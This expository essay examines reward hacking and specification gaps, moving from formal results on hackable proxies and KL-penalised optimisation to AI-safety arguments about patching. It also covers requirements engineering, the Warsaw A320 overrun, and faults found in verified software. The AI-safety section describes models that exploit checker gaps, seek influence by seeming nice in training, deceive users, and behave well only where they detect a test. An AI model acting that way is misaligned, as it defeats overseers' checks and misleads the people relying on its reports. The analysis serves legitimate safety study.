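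### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

One might look for a proxy that is simpler than the goal but never misleads. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if some change of behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, and as unhackable otherwise.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose which rooms to clean without randomizing, this pair of owner's values and robot's reward is unhackable, because a worse choice never earns more reward than a better one. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than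 cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer.

The safe version stops being safe once the robot may act at random. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) of cleaning the attic half the time gets a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen gets no reward but is worth 1. The first policy therefore gets the higher reward, even though it is worth less to the owner.

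Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Their theorem applies when the environment has finitely many states and actions, the reward depends only on the current step, and the available policies include some policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same.

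A policy's expected reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. A reward function ranks the points by how far they lie in some direction. If the points fill a region, two reward functions with different directions must rank some pair of policies differently. This is also true among policies that score nearly as high as possible, because those still fill a region.

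With finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by adding that the points must not all lie on one line. This condition is needed because, when there are only two policies and the goal ranks one higher, any proxy that distinguishes between them gives either the same ranking or the reverse.

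However, "hackable" means only that a bad trade exists somewhere, and a search may never make it. The definition also counts cases in which an excellent policy scores badly, which a search for high scores is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and suggest weighing each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting the amount of optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

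*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But an agent whose capabilities are sufficiently constrained can use an imperfect proxy and still improve on the present state.

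### When more optimisation leaves the mix unchanged

A pass/fail checker gives a search no reason to prefer gaps to right answers. The best model under a KL penalty has a known form, which Beirami and colleagues state: it produces output y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and r(y) the score. If r is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest, every accepted output becomes more likely by the same factor. The ratio of right to wrong among accepted outputs therefore stays what it was in the original model, however weak the penalty. On the easy task above, gaps make up 0.5% of accepted outputs before training and 0.5% afterwards. On the hard task they make up 98% both times, and training turns a model that nearly always fails the check into one that nearly always returns a gap.

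The ratio holds for each task separately, but the share of gaps among accepted answers in the half-and-half mixture can still rise from 1.5% to 49%, as it does with retrying.

Training may not preserve the ratio even on one task. The formula describes the ideal optimum, but a training run reinforces whatever it happens to sample, and a trick learned on one task may carry over to another. Without a penalty, every mixture of accepted outputs earns the full score, even one made up only of gaps, so the objective no longer favours the original ratio.

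A graded score offers no such protection, because a small difference in score can outweigh a large difference in how common two outputs are. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the original model produces A about 25 times as often as C. With β = 0.005, C becomes more than twice as likely as A because its score is slightly higher.

Reducing the score to pass or fail can therefore help, if the cut-off is in the right place. With a cut-off of 0.6, A and C both pass, and ideal optimisation yields an average value of 0.88, which is better than best-of-n achieves on the raw score at any n. Raising the cut-off to 0.63 lets only C through, and the average value drops to 0.4. Iyengar points out that taking the top score means depending on how reliable the score is at the very top of the scale, instead of on the average reliability of accepted answers, and which is higher has to be checked against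 data.

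## The argument carried over to AI safety, and the objections to it

A company that trains a language model looks for misbehaviour, trains the model not to repeat it, and looks again. The checker in this loop is everything that can flag a bad output, including automatic graders, paid reviewers, users who complain, and red teams (people who try to provoke failures). Several writers on AI safety doubt that this process makes a model safe, however long it goes on. Their argument has four steps:

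1. Training corrects only the failures that some checker flags.
2. What the checker accepts differs from what the developers intend.
3. A capable search finds behaviour that falls in the difference.
4. Repeated patching therefore leads to whatever the checker accepts, and a checker that no longer flags anything is no evidence of safety.

### Where the steps come from

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the case for the first step while arguing that AI developers need proofs as well as tests. They grant that testers find real failures, which developers can then fix, but testers can also miss serious ones. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users still got around its safeguards within a day.

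They also support the second step, that it is hard to specify an open-ended task without leaving a substantial gap between the specification and the intention. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) attributes this gap to limits on what people can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and see which ones work. There is no such quick test for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime. Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse, because it greatly speeds up trial and error, which works best on goals that are easy to measure.

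Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on Arbital, describes the third step. Suppose an AI judges X to be the best action, and its developers add a penalty meant to exclude everything like X. The AI may then choose the action most similar to X that avoids the penalty. For example, an AI that aims to make people happy might plan to give them heroin. If the developers forbid heroin, it may choose another drug with much the same effect. A patch can also seem to work at first, then fail when the AI becomes more capable.

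Yudkowsky expects this pattern when the AI searches for whatever meets some criterion, the possible actions are too varied for anyone to list all the close substitutes, and the AI has no exact definition of what people value. *Nearest unblocked strategy* acknowledges that these conditions don't always hold. In tic-tac-toe, one can examine every square and confirm that none is a near-substitute for the centre. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criterion for a good position. But if a weak early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board, forbidding that might lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

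For the fourth step, Christiano describes people who keep up for a time by noticing problems, improving their measures and adding restrictions. They correct the checker as well as the AI. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to work out repairs by reasoning, so they have to find repairs by trial and error too, using another easily measured target.

Christiano also worries about models that seek influence and behave well in training to get it. If developers give more influence to models that "seem nice and straightforward", seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Such a model could pass a checker that judges every output correctly, because it has done nothing wrong yet. The specification may then be fine but the check incomplete, since the situation in which the model would misbehave has not come up.

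### How firm each step is

| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training corrects only flagged failures | True by definition of the feedback, but empirical for its effects | Penalizing a few failures also removes others that no checker flagged |
| The checker differs from the intent | Empirical, and different for each task | Reviewers with more time and information keep agreeing with the checker |
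| Capable search finds the difference | Empirical, though theorems cover special cases | Stronger models exploit a fixed checker no more often than weaker ones |
| Patching leads to what the checker accepts | A theorem for the finite loop, but empirical for training | Training stalls while the checker keeps flagging failures |
| A quiet checker is no evidence of safety | Depends on how the checker was used | Models that pass turn out to be safe more often than one would otherwise expect |

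Evidence against the second step of the argument is hard to collect, because finding a gap requires a better checker, and if that checker finds nothing, it may still have missed one.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. On the easy task in the previous section, where good solutions were far more common than gaps, a thousand tries returned a gap only 0.5% of the time.

A small model shows how patching can end badly even with careful reviewers. Suppose an AI always picks the available action with the highest score, and k bad actions score higher than the best good one. Whenever the AI picks a bad action, the reviewers miss the problem with probability q. If they notice it, they forbid that action and the AI picks again. If they miss it, the patching stops there. The AI reaches the good action only if the reviewers catch all k bad ones, and if their misses are independent, the probability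 of this is

(1 − q)^k.

If reviewers have a 5% chance of missing each bad action, independently of the others, the chance that they catch all of them is about 60% for ten bad actions and 0.6% for a hundred. The process ends when reviewers see nothing left to fix, whether or not they have missed any.

Whether a checker's failure to find a counterexample is evidence of safety depends on how developers use the checker. Suppose half of all models are safe, safe models always pass a test, and unsafe ones pass it 20% of the time. If a model passes on its first attempt, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 83%. Now suppose the developers retrain every model that fails until it passes, and the retraining changes only the model's behaviour on this test. Every model eventually passes, so a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

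The argument's last claim is therefore too strong for a test that developers never train against. Such a test can still be informative, though less so if an unsafe model detects it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that a model detects features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there.

### Whether training favours what developers want

A checker with many gaps may do little harm if most of what it accepts is also what developers want, and if training tends to produce that. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, defended this view in late 2025 in *Alignment will happen by default*. He saw that more reinforcement learning produced models that better followed their developers' intent, whereas in what he calls the classic story, optimizing a proxy should make AI systems value things that people don't. He thinks that models learn what is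 good and bad from the text they are first trained on, that later training quickly pushes them towards the good, and that an aligned model can then help to supervise and align its successor.

Garriga-Alonso takes seriously the objection that these models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, and that nobody had observed them scheming to take over. Some commenters disputed his picture of honest models. One had asked a model for quotations from a document and got invented ones that looked like exactly what he wanted. Others considered this an error, not a lie. Garriga-Alonso later added a footnote saying that the post was perhaps naive.

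David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has also become more optimistic about what models learn. He used to direct a British research programme on guaranteed safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he announced his departure in April 2026 and turned to a different approach. In a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he argues that the most efficient way for a model to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. He believes frontier models have come to understand what it means to be good through this process, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought.

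Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found any such general concept. In his view, human moral judgement fails badly outside ordinary experience, and models give contradictory answers about good policies depending on the prompt.

If Dalrymple is right, endless patching may be unnecessary even by Yudkowsky's reasoning. Yudkowsky grants in *Nearest unblocked strategy* that if an AI's idea of "low-value" covered everything of low value, one instruction to avoid such things would replace all the patches. He doubts that labelled examples could convey this idea, because a concept that humans express in one word, such as "poisonous", can describe a set of molecules with a very complicated shape.

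In the small model above, each patch would remove more bad actions if the AI better understood the developers' intent. Suppose the hundred bad actions fall into ten families, and forbidding one action also teaches the AI to avoid the rest of its family. The reviewers then have to catch only ten actions, and the chance of reaching the good action rises from 0.6% to about 60%.

But a model can understand what people want without reliably doing it. Dalrymple himself says that models often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. He expects such a student to improve with practice. Whether a model also improves will depend partly on what the checker rewards. Under ideal training with a KL penalty, a pass/fail checker would preserve a model's tendency to mostly do the right thing, but a graded score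 could favour outputs that score well without being what the designer wants.

Christiano sees one reason for optimism in the fact that training modifies successful models gradually. It may therefore produce a model that does roughly the right thing before any model is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once models are that sophisticated, however, a little more influence-seeking may improve the score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal.

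### Whether catastrophes are easier to specify

Designers may be able to rule out the worst outcomes without defining the best ones. The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

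The specification need not cover everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by ambition and put a complete one at the top, well above handwritten rules for limited safety properties. One of their near-term examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also discuss "conservative" conditions, which are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary, and so may forbid some safe behavior in order to avoid gaps.

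In the comments under his essay, Christiano agrees that the most blatant disasters are easier to exclude. For example, developers could train an AI to choose actions by predicting which ones will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable, and people would not accept a video of robots killing someone. But he thinks this isn't the important part of specifying an objective, and that focusing on it makes people optimistic about inadequate solutions. The videos could still look fine while things went badly wrong in ways too complicated for people to understand.

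Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that an AI could tamper with the cameras, a danger Christiano had himself described. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering involve intermediate stages that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize, though he expects this defence to fail eventually.

If catastrophes are easier to recognize, the miss rate in the small model falls. If it falls from 5% to 0.1%, reviewers have about a 90% chance of catching all hundred bad actions.

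Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing the specification is difficult. "Harm" is vague, and measurable substitutes for it are subject to Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human behaviour may not solve this, because several goals can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. They note that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal specification too.

The world model can also be wrong. In the pedestrian-crossing example, leaving out the 30-second limit was a mistake about what the designer wanted, whereas entering the road's width as 32 metres was a mistake about the world. A proof based on the wrong width would still be logically valid.

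In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis objects that a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. The speaker likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several. The talk's example is a proposal to require proof that a DNA synthesizer's products are safe for humans, which the speaker thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Checking against a list of forbidden pathogens would require far less biology, but the list might not include a slightly altered pathogen, which is another case of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

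Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the charge that the world is too complex to model. The first is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved for those steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step reduces the guarantee to about 37%, while a rate of one in a million leaves it at about 99.9%.

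They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is only a partial answer, because the AI needs accurate predictions for the plan it chooses, while the verifier needs them for every plan it might approve. Finally, they answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

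### Limiting the search

Developers could also limit how hard an AI searches. Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification to be something a system can satisfy completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure". Yudkowsky recommends letting an AI use only approved kinds of strategy, rather than any kind that isn't forbidden. By default, the AI then can't use a strategy that nobody has thought of, but it also can't use many good strategies.

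An AI may keep optimizing even when its goal can be fully met. If it maximizes the *probability* of meeting the goal, it still has a reason to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%, perhaps by drastic means. If the goal required only a 99% probability, the AI could stop there.

It is hard to know when to stop a search early, because the score can keep rising after the true value has peaked, as it did in the best-of-n example.

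Limits on AI systems also have to hold when developers and countries compete. *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that AI systems restricted to giving advice will stay that way, because a user can ask for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat this in a simple loop. Christiano expects countries that "really put on the brakes" to fall behind economically and militarily. Both are predictions about what people will do, and it would be evidence against them if competing developers kept to a limit for years.

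## Verification, validation and the record of wrong requirements

Software engineers have long dealt with programs that meet their specification and still fail the people who ordered them. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes two questions that the software engineer Barry Boehm posed in 1984: "am I building the product right?", which verification answers, and "am I building the right product?", which validation answers. The quality standard ISO 9000 likewise defines verification as confirming that a product fulfils its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it fulfils the requirements for a particular intended use.

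A counterexample loop only performs verification, which a computer can carry out. The designer's intent is considered only during validation, when somebody compares the specification or the finished product with its purpose. The programmer did this by looking at the empty list and seeing that it was useless.

### The machine and its environment

What a customer wants from software usually concerns something outside the computer. Someone who orders a lift controller wants the lift to come to the right floor and doesn't care which signals the computer sends to the motor. The programmer, however, can only make the computer send signals. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997, explains how the two are connected. The definitions in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* come from that paper and distinguish the following:

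- The requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants the machine to bring about in the world.
- The domain assumptions, E, describe how the world behaves without the machine or in spite of it.
- The specification, S, is a condition that a programmer can implement directly.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R must follow logically from E and S together. In his lift, a sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The machine switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches too high. The machine still meets S, and the deduction is still valid,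 but E is false.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the program meet S? | Verification, by tests or proof |
| Does R follow from E and S? | Verification, by logic |
| Is E true? | Validation, by examining the world |
| Is R what the customer wants? | Validation, by asking the customer |

People have found bugs even in formally verified programs, but a flawless proof would still leave the last two questions open. Jackson gives a reason why these questions are hard to treat formally. Engineers build keyboards so that it is always clear whether a key was pressed, but ordinary words for things in the world are less precise. In an airline system, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight. Whoever formalizes R has to decide, and the customer may have meant the opposite.

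R may also depend on something the machine can't observe. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program could do this. The designer has to add new equipment or settle for a substitute that the machine can observe.

### A false assumption at Warsaw

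On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One pilot and one passenger died.

Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft, must not deploy in the air, so the A320's computers had to detect when the aircraft had landed. They allowed the reversers to deploy only when each main landing gear bore at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft, could deploy only if that condition was met or wheel speed exceeded 72 knots on both sides.

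The pilots came in about 20 knots faster than recommended, with a tailwind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers began to work only then. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about another four seconds. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

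The systems met their specification, but the requirement that the aircraft can brake once it is on the runway failed because an aircraft on the runway did not always have its weight on both main gears. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde writes that the accident "might have resulted" from a related assumption, that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway. This assumption is false when the wheels slide on a layer of water. The speed and tailwind also made the aircraft harder to stop.

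The landing test had rejected a real landing, so it was too strict. A looser test would have released the reversers sooner at Warsaw, but it might also have released them in flight.

### How often the requirements are at fault

Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) examines errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. All had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* reports that requirements were their most common source. The sample includes only errors that testing caught, and testers are least likely to catch mistakes they share with the people who wrote the requirements.

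For her own study, Prokop worked with two NASA teams to collect 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software in use behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss or a close call. About 90% came from aerospace, and the rest were well-known medical and commercial cases. The software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped or stalled in the others. Only 16% came from programming errors in the traditional sense, and none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. In 40%, extra code could have averted the problem, and Prokop links these cases to missing requirements and unanticipated situations.

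That 40% reflects the teams' judgment, with hindsight, of whether more code would have helped, so it is not a count of wrong requirements. Prokop thinks engineers could have prevented many of these errors by writing requirements in advance with far more detail than they contain in practice. Her example is the F-22 fighters whose software failed when they crossed the international date line in 2007. A realistic test might have been a better way to find that fault than a requirement to consider the date line.

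The figure also leaves out some false assumptions about the world. Gemini 5 landed 130 km short in 1965 because of an error in the data on the Earth's rotation. Prokop classifies this as a data error with no code missing, but in Jackson's terms E was wrong. The true share of faulty requirements and assumptions could therefore be higher or lower than 40%. A collection of failures also doesn't show how often software with a wrong requirement still works well enough.

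Writing several versions of a program from the same specification offers limited protection. Prokop cites an experiment in which such versions, written separately, failed together more often than they would have by chance. She recommends that a backup program start from different requirements.

Requirements also keep changing after the design is finished. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers continue to learn what spacecraft software needs to do after it is in use. A specification validated before launch can therefore turn out to be incomplete.

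### Specifications that hold emptily

Suppose a specification requires that every request eventually receive a grant. A system in which nobody can make a request satisfies it because there are no requests to grant, which engineers call vacuous satisfaction.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, mention studies in which the engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

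Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes one way to detect vacuity, which is to strengthen a property that holds and check whether it still holds. If "every request receives a grant" holds, one can try "every request receives a grant and shuts down the computer". If that holds too, there were probably no requests.

The empty list from the sorting example fails this test of usefulness. It contains no numbers to compare, so it satisfies both "each number is at least as large as the one before" and the stronger condition "each number is at least a million larger than the one before". A row of zeros satisfies only the weaker condition. A vacuity check would therefore flag the empty list but not the zeros, which are just as useless.

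Verification tools can run such checks automatically. Certora's *Checking Specifications* gives an example from a program that keeps account balances. A rule starts by assuming that account zero has a balance of 0, but the program never returns a balance for that account. No execution gets past the assumption, so anything the rule asserts afterwards holds. To detect this, Certora's tool adds an always-false assertion to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no execution reached the end.

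If the assumptions E contradict each other, the relation E, S ⊢ R holds for any requirement R, because anything follows from a contradiction. Van Lamsweerde therefore also requires the assumptions and the specification S to be consistent with each other.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Consistent assumptions can still fail because of what the machine does. Specifications for controllers, programs that react continually to their surroundings, often have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system achieves its goal". Suppose a robot must clean an office every night, on the assumption that the staff eventually go home. A robot that parks in the doorway and lets nobody out meets this specification without cleaning anything. There is no counterexample, because the robot never allows a night when the staff go home and the office stays dirty.

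A vacuity check would catch this robot, since the staff don't go home in any run. The check could miss a robot that blocks the door only when the office is very dirty, because the assumption holds on other nights.

Jackson's definition of E excludes such assumptions. He admits only statements that are true whatever the machine does, and wants them to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. "The staff eventually go home" doesn't qualify if the robot can prevent it. The fault arises when a designer combines the assumption and the goal in one "if … then" formula and lets the synthesiser make that formula true in any way it can.

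The designer could forbid the robot to stand in doorways, but the robot might then hide the keys. A broader repair is to require that the staff always have some way to go home, whatever the robot has done so far. This rules out both behaviours. Its effect depends on which exits the model includes, however, and if windows are among them, the robot may still block the door. The requirement also doesn't stop the robot from making the staff's departure slow or unpleasant.

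Another repair is to drop the assumption and require a clean office every night. If the robot can't clean around people, no controller can guarantee this, because the staff might stay. The loop would report that no solution exists, even though a robot that waits for the staff to leave would satisfy the designer. For assumptions that can fail at a definite moment, such as "nobody enters during cleaning", the designer can require the robot to keep its guarantees at least until that moment. The robot then can't satisfy the specification by breaking a guarantee first and the assumption later.

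### What other validation methods can miss

A coverage check finds which parts of a design the specification constrains. The tester changes the design and runs the checker again. If a sorting program still passes after the tester makes it return zeros, the specification is missing the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input. Many changes that pass are harmless, such as a faster method of sorting, so a person has to judge each one.

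Changing existing code reveals little about code that nobody wrote. Prokop says tests based on the requirements or the existing code have the same problem. She suggests testing with unusual conditions and random inputs, along with realistic tests that include the actual hardware.

Simulation lets people watch the design operate and notice behaviour that no written rule forbids. But a simulator contains its own assumptions about the world. If a simulated A320 always landed on both main gears at once, the simulation would never show the nine-second delay at Warsaw.

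*Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research, finds that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field in which the system will operate. A reviewer who shares a designer's false assumption may approve it.

Van Lamsweerde describes a more systematic approach called obstacle analysis, a search for counterexamples to the assumptions themselves. In his example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start. The analyst negates this assumption and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. On a hot day, the air conditioner may switch on and speed up the engine while the driver wants the car to stay still. The designers could then have the driver press a button to release the handbrake instead. The analysis finds this case only if somebody has told the analyst, or encoded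 in the tool, how air conditioners affect engines.

### Asking the user where candidates differ

Adding a worked example to a weak specification, as Solar-Lezama suggests, helps only if the programmer thinks of the right one, such as a list with a repeated number. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) developed a method by which the computer can find such examples. It uses distinguishing inputs, on which two programs give different outputs although both fit every answer so far. An oracle, which Jha and Seshia note can be a human user, then supplies the correct output.

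Suppose a user wants a program that sorts, and the candidates are programs that return the input unchanged, reverse it, sort it, sort it and drop repeats, return zeros, or return an empty list. The loop could proceed like this:

1. The user gives one example, that [1, 2] should produce [1, 2]. This leaves the programs that return the input unchanged, sort it, or sort it and drop repeats.
2. The computer finds that the first two of these differ on [2, 1] and asks for the correct output. The user answers [1, 2], which eliminates the program that returns its input unchanged.
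3. The two programs left differ on [2, 2]. The user answers [2, 2], which eliminates the one that drops repeats.
4. No two remaining programs differ on any input, so the loop returns the program that sorts.

The user never had to think of repeated numbers or define a permutation. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two programs the computer compared, so N candidates need at most N − 1 questions.

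An ordinary counterexample loop stops at the first candidate that satisfies the specification, even if others behave differently, whereas this loop continues until all the remaining candidates behave alike. Suppose the class contains a program that gives the output the user wants on every input, and the user always answers correctly. No answer can eliminate that program, so every program left at the end must behave exactly as it does. The chosen program therefore gives the outputs the user wants, although the user may still care about speed or memory, which the questions don't cover.

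If the user mistakenly answers [2] for the input [2, 2], that single error makes the loop discard the correct program and return the one that drops repeats, with no sign that anything went wrong. Questions can also have more than one good answer, as when two routes tie for shortest. If no candidate matches all of the user's choices between tied routes, the loop may eliminate every good program.

The method is more reliable when something other than a person can supply the correct outputs. Jha and colleagues applied it to deobfuscation, which means finding a clear equivalent for deliberately confusing code, such as malware. In that case, one can get the correct outputs by running the confusing code.

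The result also depends on the candidates. If they don't include the program that sorts and keeps repeats, two programs remain after the user's first example, and the question about [2, 1] eliminates the one that returns its input unchanged. The loop then returns the program that drops repeats. The user never gets a question about [2, 2], because no other candidate remains that would give a different output. Padhye and Aldrich (2021), in *Oracle Guided Program Synthesis*, explain that the candidates in this method are the programs one can build from a given set of components, such as addition and multiplication, so whoever picks the components determines which questions can come up.

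Suppose engineers had used this method to choose the A320's rule for releasing the reversers, and one candidate required weight on both main landing gears while another required weight on either. These rules differ when only one gear bears weight, as happened for nine seconds at Warsaw, so the computer would have prompted an engineer to decide that case. An engineer thinking of a crosswind landing might have chosen to release the reversers, while one thinking of a faulty sensor in flight might have chosen not to. If every candidate had required weight on both gears, the computer would not have prompted anyone to consider the case.

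## Faults found in verified software and machine-checked proofs

A program with a machine-checked proof can still fail. The specification may omit a condition that users need, or state one wrongly. Unverified code around the proved part, such as the code that reads files or network packets, may contain bugs. The checker may accept an invalid proof. Researchers have documented all three kinds of fault, but have found very few faults in the logic that the proofs covered.

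### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 faults, 11 of them in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three more were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, although they looked specifically for faults there.

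Many of the shim-layer faults came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server was written as if one read from a network connection would return a whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. It also discarded the old saved copy of its state before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's method requires a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could bring back an old value, and a user could then see a reply but not the request it answered.

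One fault was in code that Verdi's tools generated from the proved part itself. The proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to recognise a request that it had already carried out. Clients repeat a request when they get no answer, so without this check someone who withdraws £50 once could lose £100. IronFleet's program did recognise repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

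The developers replied that they had known about the omission. They did not take linearizability, the guarantee that IronFleet claims, to require carrying out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

This gap had done no harm because the people who wrote the program knew what it was for. A proposer with only the specification might have left the feature out. Even a crude search can find the gap. The researchers built a tool that automates a coverage check by disabling random pieces of chosen functions. For one function, the tool took 18 attempts on average to produce a program that passed without recognising repeats, and for another it took 8,015. A good record for verified software written by people may therefore overstate how well the same specifications would work in an automatic loop.

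Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record to redundancy. A proved component can violate its intended properties only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. Mistakes made independently will rarely match. Searching for a program that meets the specification removes that independence, because the search can end on a program that fits a mistake in the specification.

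The other specification fault was in a sample program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then posts a message announcing it. The program was supposed to check that anyone who saw the message could also see the photo, but it tested the message a second time instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

The faults in the verification tools could have let through much worse programs. IronFleet's build program read only the first message in the verifier's report. If the prover had crashed, the notice came in a later message, so the build program recorded a success. IronFleet also came with a prover that could not start because its libraries were incompatible. Together, these two faults let any program pass, even one that asserted a contradiction. A third fault produced a report of no errors when a user interrupted verification. All three were outside the part of the verifier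 that reasons about proofs.

The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports on four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers declined to compare the totals for verified and unverified systems because the unverified ones were larger, had many more users and were examined differently.

### A verified compiler and a verified compression library

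In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

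One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. Six of its faults silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the proved part. In one case, CompCert wrongly compared −1 with a number that is either 0 or 1, because it treated the comparison as unsigned.

Two more faults came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which runs next, rejected CompCert's output, so users would have got an error message rather than a faulty program. The researchers also found a few crashes. Fonseca and colleagues put the total for CompCert at 11.

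Csmith found no faults in CompCert's middle stage, which optimises the program, although it found some there in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had revealed no case in which CompCert's latest development version produced wrong code. Csmith did not yet generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result covers only part of C. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to the conversions that had gone wrong.

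A compiler suits this approach because its specification can come close to what people want from it. They mostly want the compiled program to behave as the source code prescribes, and the C standard describes that behaviour in detail. IronFleet's developers, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what a user was entitled to expect.

In lean-zip, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved theorems about it in Lean. One theorem states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. This theorem alone would also hold if compression and decompression both left the data unchanged. The project's other proofs cover the compression format.

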